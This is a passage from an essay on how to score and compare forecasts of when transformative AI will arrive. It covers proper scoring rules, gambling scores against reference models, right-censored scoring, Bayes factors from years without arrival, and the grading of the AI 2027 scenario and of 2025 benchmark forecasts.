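Suppose the baseline gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, and a forecaster believes it is 30%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.81 if transformative AI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. The skill score divides the forecaster's Brier score by the baseline's, so the same squared error counts 81 times as much if there is no arrival. To get the best average skill score, the forecaster would have to report 0.5% instead of 30%. Gneiting and Raftery note that the incentive to misreport becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows,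 but the arrival of transformative AI is a single event.

Forecasters can also game questions that can close early, such as those about an arrival, which close when the event happens. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. In its example, Alex has a 20% chance of losing their job in this week's performance review and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before the question closed, this forecast would score 36 points on average. Forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards would score 68, because if Alex lost the job this week, the 99% would be the only forecast scored. Metaculus therefore assigns a score of zero to the time between an early result and the planned closing date. The honest forecast then scores 56 on average and the dishonest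 one 48.

### Betting against a reference model

Some predictions, like Amodei's "2026-2027", have no probabilities attached. Seismologists often have to score predictions of this kind. In *Gambler's scores for earthquake prediction*, Zhuang treats each one as a bet of some of the forecaster's reputation against a reference model, which gives the prediction a probability $p$ of coming true. A forecaster who stakes one credit loses it if the prediction fails and wins $(1-p)/p$ credits if it succeeds. If the reference model is right, the average gain is zero, whatever the forecaster predicts.

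The table applies this to arrival dates, with B as the reference model.

| Prediction | Probability under B | Credits won if it comes true | Average gain if A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 99 | 9 |
| 2027 to 2036 | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 2027 to 2100 | 74% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

"Some time this century" now scores almost nothing, although it is very likely to come true. Someone who believes A expects the same score from naming one year as from naming all ten, because the higher score for a correct single year exactly offsets the lower chance of being right. Their expected score falls only if they predict a wider window than the one they believe in.

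Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, used this method to assess a computer program for predicting large earthquakes. The program had issued 29 alarms, most lasting about nine months, for regions including Japan, California and Italy. The reference model assumed that earthquakes occur randomly at their historical rate in each place, which gave the alarms probabilities of success from about 1% to 29%.

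The total score depended on how to treat four disputed alarms. One was a 2003 memo about California that used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake" but didn't give a time window or define the target earthquake. A large earthquake followed. Under the reference model, the alarm had a 2.3% chance of success, so counting it as a success earned 43 credits. Another alarm, worth 37 credits, came out after the earthquake it was supposed to predict because the data had arrived late.

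The program gained 84.4 credits under a loose reading, which counts all four disputed alarms as successes. A strict reading drops three of them and counts the fourth as a failure, which leaves the program with 2 successes, 24 false alarms and a loss of 4.15 credits. Zechar and Zhuang also simulated a million gamblers who bet at random according to the reference model. Fewer than 0.009% of them beat the program's score under the loose reading, but almost 94% beat it under the strict one.

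The same could easily happen with AI forecasts. If Amodei's prediction had a 5% chance under some reference model, it would earn 19 credits or lose 1, depending on what counts as "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". No scoring rule can fix this ambiguity after the event, because the judges will already know which definition makes the forecast succeed.

The gambling score is also cruder than the log score. If a reference model gives an event a 10% chance, a forecaster who gives it 11% and one who gives it 90% both have reason to bet on it, and they win or lose the same amount. Forecasters can also avoid losses by making no prediction. The earthquake program never predicted that an area would be quiet, so it lost no points for seven large earthquakes that struck outside its alarms.

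### What precision is worth

People don't always want the answer that is most likely to be true. A coarse estimate is more likely to be right than a precise one, but it tells the listener less. Yaniv and Foster examined this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, using three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference.

When people give a range, it contains the true answer less often than they claim. Psychologists usually blame overconfidence, but people may also give up some accuracy to make their ranges narrower and more useful to the listener. If so, a forecaster who names "2029 or 2030" may be less sure of those years than they sound.

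The interval score sets a fixed trade-off between the two aims. Lower scores are better. If A is right, its own 80% interval, from 1 to 9 years, gets an average score of 9. Widening it to the full ten years raises the average to 10, and narrowing it to between 3 and 7 years raises it to 13. A forecaster who knows the rule therefore has no reason to choose a narrower range to sound informative, or a wider one to be safe.

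There is more evidence on the precision of probabilities. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this example and tests whether numbers would have been better than words. Many foreign policy analysts think world politics is too complex for exact probabilities to mean anything.

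Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament for American intelligence agencies. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. They rounded the forecasts to match the vaguer language that analysts use, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original forecasts. Phrases such as "we judge" divide the scale from 0 to 100% into two categories, levels of confidence divide it into three, and the official American list of probability words divides it into seven.

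Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule, and wasn't limited to people with unusual education or skill with numbers. Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

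Rare events matter here because the chance that transformative AI arrives in any particular year may be small. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is 2%. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0 to about 14%, so rounding to its midpoint turns 2% into 7%. If the chance stays the same every year, this rounding raises the probability of arrival within ten years from 18% to 52%.

This evidence supports giving exact probabilities, but not necessarily narrow windows or detailed scenarios. The tournament's questions had clear answers that judges could check within a few years, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. People forecasting transformative AI have had no feedback like this on its arrival date, so the second digit of their probabilities may contain less information.

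## Judging forecasts before the event

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, anyone judging the forecasts then will have only a lower bound on the arrival date. Statisticians call such data right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event, as when a medical study ends while some of its patients are still alive.

Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved is the simplest approach, and it favors forecasters who predict early arrival. Suppose 100 technologies each have a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, so the average wait is 20 years. After five years, about 22 of them will have arrived, with an average wait of 2.4 years. If only those 22 are scored, forecasters who said "two or three years" will look accurate and those who said 20 will look badly wrong.

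Another shortcut is to score unresolved forecasts as if the event happened today. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, a scorer who pretends it arrived on the last day of that year will find that hypothesis A (2027 to 2036) beats hypothesis B (2027 to 2126) by 10 to 1. But the five years without arrival favour B by 1.9 to 1.

Scoring early is also unfair to predictions that something won't happen. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten qualitative forecasts about AI five months before the end of the year they cover. A forecast that AI won't do something by December can fail in July, but it can't succeed until the year is over, so an early count of such forecasts can find only failures. One of the ten was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The forecaster first decided that it had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found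 the case more ambiguous.

### Scoring up to a fixed date

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, describe a better method. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast covers the next seven days and the river often doesn't flood in that time. Their method cuts off the forecast at the same date as the observations and then applies an ordinary proper score. It counts all the probability after the cutoff as one outcome, "not yet".

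For the CRPS, this means adding up the squared errors only as far as the cutoff $\tau$:

$$\text{CRPS}_\tau = \int_0^\tau \left(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge T\}\right)^2 dt.$$

The log score becomes $\ln f(T)$ if the event has happened by the cutoff and $\ln S(\tau)$ if it hasn't. The table shows both scores for A and B at the end of 2031, five years after the start.

| What has happened by the end of 2031 | A's CRPS (lower is better) | B's CRPS | A's log score (higher is better) | B's log score |
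|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | 0.42 | 0.004 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| Arrival in mid-2030 | 0.64 | 1.38 | −2.30 | −4.61 |

B scores better if transformative AI has not arrived, and A scores better if it arrived in 2030. In the first row, the log scores differ by 0.64, the natural logarithm of the 1.9 to 1 Bayes factor.

To test the method, Taggart and his co-authors simulated 10,000 products, each of which fails after three random periods averaging three, two and one months. The best forecaster knows the first two periods and the true distribution of the third. A pessimist also knows the first two periods but thinks the third averages only half a month. When the team scored only the products that failed within four months, about 21% of the total, the pessimist won, with an average CRPS of 0.237 against 0.315. With the corrected score and a six-month cutoff, the best forecaster won, with an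 average of 0.232 against 0.275.

They also tested a score proposed for medical forecasts. If the event happens by the cutoff, the score covers all future dates; otherwise, it covers only dates up to the cutoff. It therefore penalizes probability on late dates only when the event happens by the cutoff, which gives forecasters a reason to predict dates that are too early. With a two-month cutoff, the pessimist again got the best score.

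Even with the corrected score, the ranking of forecasters can still change with the cutoff. One simulated forecaster knew the first two periods but expected the third to last three months instead of one. Another knew only the first period but made no mistakes about the rest. The first forecaster did better with a six-month cutoff (0.380 against 0.440) and slightly worse with a twelve-month cutoff (0.943 against 0.920). Anyone comparing AI forecasts should therefore announce the cutoff dates in advance, so that supporters of each forecast can't pick the date that suits them.

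### Why nobody can score an expected date

When observation stops at a cutoff, a score can still give forecasters a reason to report their true medians and other percentiles, but not their true means. Suppose two forecasters both spread a probability of two-thirds evenly over the next 20 years. One spreads the remaining third evenly over the following ten years, which gives a mean wait of 15 years. The other puts it all in the 21st year, which gives a mean of 13.5. Both have a median of 15 years. An observer who stops after 20 years sees only the period on which they agree, so no score can give each of them a reason to report their own mean. Taggart and colleagues prove this in general.

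The median is less limited, but until the cutoff passes a forecaster's median, the score treats the two as equal. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, medians of 2038 and 2100 get the same perfect score. In the simulation, two forecasters' 90th percentiles lay beyond the six-month cutoff in about 97% of cases. It took more than 10,000 cases to separate the forecasters reliably, though 500,000 were enough. Others can check a forecast much sooner if the forecaster publishes a whole distribution, or at least some early percentiles.

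The method works well when there are many cases. Taggart and colleagues compared two flood forecasting systems over 665 issue times at eight places on an Australian river system. At more than 81% of those times, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within seven days. The difference between the systems' scores was still statistically significant. Forecasts of transformative AI, by contrast, all concern a single arrival.

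### When observation stops at different times

Hospital patients stop being observed at different times, when they go home or die. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to such cases. The method passes the forecast through whatever process hid some of the outcomes, then scores the result against what remained visible.

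The difficulty is that when an event does happen, the scorer may not know how much longer observation would have continued. Jonkers and his co-authors average over the possibilities. Let $Y$ be the time when observation ended, $\delta$ be 1 if it ended with the event and 0 otherwise, and $G(s)$ be the chance that observation would have lasted beyond time $s$. Their version of the CRPS is

$$\int_0^Y F(s)^2\,ds+\delta\int_Y^\infty \frac{G(s)}{G(Y)}\left(1-F(s)\right)^2ds.$$

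The first part of the score penalizes forecasters for saying the event would already have happened when it hadn't. The second part penalizes them for doubting that it would have happened by later dates, with less weight on dates by which the observer would probably have stopped watching. If everyone stops watching at $\tau$, the score is the same as Taggart's.

$G$ must not depend on the forecast. Some earlier scores fill in the hidden outcomes using weights that should come from the true distribution of event times. Nobody knows that distribution, so users may take the weights from the forecast they are scoring. Jonkers and colleagues tested this by comparing the true distribution with four wrong forecasts, using 1,000 simulated cases under each of four patterns of censoring. Their own scores ranked the true distribution first under all four patterns. A log score with weights from the forecast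 ranked it second under three patterns. A ranked probability score, which is related to the CRPS, ranked it second under two patterns and last under another.

They designed that last pattern to show what goes wrong. Half of the events actually came in the middle of the period and half at the very end, but observation stopped before the middle in about 60% of cases. The wrong forecasts put nearly everything at the end. When observation stopped before the event, the faulty score in effect used the forecast itself to fill in the missing outcome, then gave the forecast credit for matching it. As a result, the best of the wrong forecasts scored 4.60 and the true distribution scored 6.25, where lower is better. Under a score of this kind, someone who expects transformative AI in 2090 would get credit now, as if the forecast had already proved correct.

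The corrected scores assume that, given what the forecaster knew, the time when observation stops is independent of when the event would have come. Fixing the stopping date in advance satisfies this assumption, but deciding to score everyone after a dramatic product launch, or after a war has destroyed chip factories, violates it.

### How little waiting shows

Good scores can't get more out of the years without an arrival than those years contain. Compare two hypotheses, one with a constant hazard rate of 3% a year and the other with 10%. Their median waits are 23 and 7 years, which is a large disagreement. After $t$ years without transformative AI, the Bayes factor in favour of the lower rate is

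$$\frac{e^{-0.03t}}{e^{-0.10t}} = e^{0.07t}.$$

| Years without arrival | Bayes factor for the 3% rate | Probability of the 3% rate, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 52% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 20 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 33 | 10 | 91% |

Five years without transformative AI will barely move someone undecided between annual rates of 3% and 10%, and it takes about 33 years without it to favour the 3% rate by 10 to 1. Even if transformative AI arrives after exactly five years, that favours the 10% rate by only 2.3 to 1, because an early arrival is also possible at the 3% rate.

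We can learn more about a forecast by waiting if its spread is small. Suppose Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" meant 95%, and a rival forecast gives the same period 25%. If 2030 ends without the event, the evidence will favour the rival forecast by 15 to 1.

### "Off on timing"

Forecasters whose predicted date has passed often say they were right about what would happen and wrong only about when. Philip Tetlock often heard this defence in his study of 284 experts, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts whose confident predictions had failed also said that the event had almost happened, or that an outside shock had prevented it. They used such defences much more readily than experts whose predictions had come true, who seldom asked whether they had just been lucky.

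A forecaster's defence that they had allowed for a late date is sometimes fair, depending on how much probability they gave to late dates beforehand. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution gave a 37% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive after January 2033, so he could fairly use this defence in 2033 if such AI had not arrived by then.

Suppose one forecaster puts 90% on arrival in the next five years and spreads the other 10% evenly over the following ten. A rival puts 30% on the first five years and spreads 70% evenly over the following fifty. If the five years pass without arrival, the rival leads by 7 to 1, having given that outcome 70% rather than 10%. If transformative AI then arrives two years later, that favours the first forecaster by 5 to 1, because their remaining probability was spread over ten years rather than fifty. The rival still leads, but only by 1.4 to 1. This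 method therefore gives the first forecaster substantial credit for being nearly right, without a special exception for near misses.

A forecaster who never gives a probability distribution and says "it's still coming" after every missed date can't earn any credit this way, because that claim fits every year equally well.

Events can also arrive earlier than forecast. Astral Codex Ten praises a scenario for the years to 2026 that Kokotajlo published in 2021, and lists some errors in it. For example, he expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. These errors hardly matter for judging whether he understood where AI was going, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to use his arrival dates, since he expected the Diplomacy result to take about four years and it took little more than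 one.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Even if we learn little from the arrival date for decades, forecasters can specify what they expect to happen before transformative AI arrives. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction (powerful AI by early 2027), but wishes the company had also made predictions for the period before then.

*AI 2027* did make such predictions, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened. For each number in the scenario, the team calculated how fast the real quantity had moved relative to the predicted one, so a pace of 100% means that it moved as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on track, although the race between the leading American companies was closer than the scenario had described. In July 2026 the project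 revised its estimate of the pace towards 75%.

The scenario places the step from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of this pace, the step would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to December 2028. The team also expects growth in compute and in the number of researchers to slow. Combining that slowdown with the 65% pace moved its dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

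The 65% depends on several choices about how to grade:

- The team averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, which the team considers less central.
- METR's time horizons, measured at an 80% success rate, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model that reached the scenario's dates. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had actually published, which contained an error.
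- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario's leading company got there in June.

The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a team member said this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about the level of the speed-up, and less because the speed-up had grown slowly. A METR trial had found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in early 2025, so the team's starting estimate had been too high. AI Futures Project told another commenter that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 10% to 20%, but it actually rose from 0% to 10%. Comparing the final level with the original starting point gives a pace of 0, while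 comparing the two increases gives a pace of 1.

One of the largest misses may partly reflect flaws in the benchmark. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored at most 84%.

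*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a self-assessment, but it publishes its numbers, and its choices mostly lowered the grade. A bigger weakness is that some of AI 2027's most important claims can't be graded yet. A commenter on the forum version points out that nobody can check whether a model was aligned until something goes wrong, and nothing in 2025 tested whether AI that automates coding would lead to superintelligence within a year.

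### Short questions and long ones

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
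|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good for a year in which some scores rose enormously. The same people did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also somewhat overestimated benchmark progress and greatly underestimated revenue.

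Other groups did much worse on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A forecaster who misses by this much needs to revise their view of AI progress, but one question isn't enough to tell how far.

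The best short-term forecasters aren't necessarily the best guides to the arrival date. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on short-term forecasts as those who expected them later; the second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI explains why this can happen with the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose median arrival dates were then decades apart. They disagreed less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about what high scores would mean for the arrival of AGI.

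A short-term result helps to choose between two theories only if it was more likely under one than the other. If a benchmark score has a 60% chance under a theory of early arrival and a 50% chance under a theory of late arrival, reaching that score favours early arrival by only 1.2 to 1. A report that AI research has doubled its pace, with a 40% chance under the first theory and 10% under the second, would favour early arrival by 4 to 1. A few questions on which the theories differ this much are more useful than a long list of benchmarks on which they nearly agree, and people who disagree about the arrival date should look for such questions together.

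Similarly, when the institute scored the short-term questions in its tournament, it found no clear link between people's accuracy on them and their estimates of the risk of human extinction. Forecasters with good records still deserve more trust about the next year or two, but their records count for much less when predicting an arrival decades away, because someone who can extend a trend for twelve months may not know when it will break.

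### Rewards for forecasts that may never resolve

Forecasters try harder when they are rewarded for accuracy, but a prize awarded in 2060 would motivate few of them. One solution is reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without talking to each other, and each person's reward depends on how close they come to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best way to predict its median is to look for the truth too.

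Karger and his co-authors tried this method on questions whose answers they could check, and it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from an ordinary proper score. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the method where forecasters disagree as deeply as they do about AI. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 40% chance by 2035 and expects the other group's median to be 15%. With a squared-error penalty, they expect to lose 0.0625 by reporting 40% and nothing by reporting 15%. The method then penalizes anyone who knows something the others don't, and the result depends on who is in the other group. An AI researcher would have to guess the opinion of superforecasters in one tournament and of other AI researchers in the next.

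A self-resolving market also pays people according to other people's forecasts. In a version that Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed in 2023, participants update a shared probability one after another, and the market stops at a random point. The last forecast then stands in for the real outcome. If $p_0$ is the probability before someone's update, $p_1$ the probability after it and $q$ the final one, their payment is

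$$q\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

Someone who moves the market from 20% to 30% gains 0.055 if the market ends at 35% and loses 0.053 if it ends at 15%. Participants gain by adding information that later participants will accept.

Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under certain conditions, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Their proof assumes that participants start from a common prior and differ only in their evidence, but people who forecast transformative AI disagree about the prior. If all the participants share a mistake, the final forecast will contain it too, and the market will pay them for repeating it.

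Bets are settled by the real outcome, but it is hard to infer people's beliefs from them. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Someone who ignores interest should accept Yudkowsky's side only if they think the chance of that happening is above 50%. But someone who can earn 5% a year above inflation for 13 years should accept it if they think the chance is above about 6%. Whether a person accepts these terms therefore depends as much on their use for money as on their beliefs. Ordinary bets on early arrival are even harder to interpret, because the winner would collect just as transformative AI was changing what money is worth.

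### Calibration and a single event

Some critics object that probabilities for the arrival date can never be right or wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues say that one of the field's main weaknesses is a lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

The objection is correct about calibration, but we can compare two forecasts without measuring calibration. A single arrival date favours whichever forecast gave it more probability, sometimes by 10 to 1 and sometimes by 2 to 1. Forecasters can also say in advance which dates would count against them.

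A forecaster can also demonstrate calibration on other events, but this takes many questions. Suppose someone says 70% each time, and we want to know whether the events happen 70% of the time or only half the time. If 70% is correct, it takes about 28 independent questions on average to reach a Bayes factor of 10 to 1 favoring 70%. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one year of fast progress can settle a dozen of them in the same direction. Seven of the 15 numbers in the grading of *AI 2027* were about compute, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent tests would.
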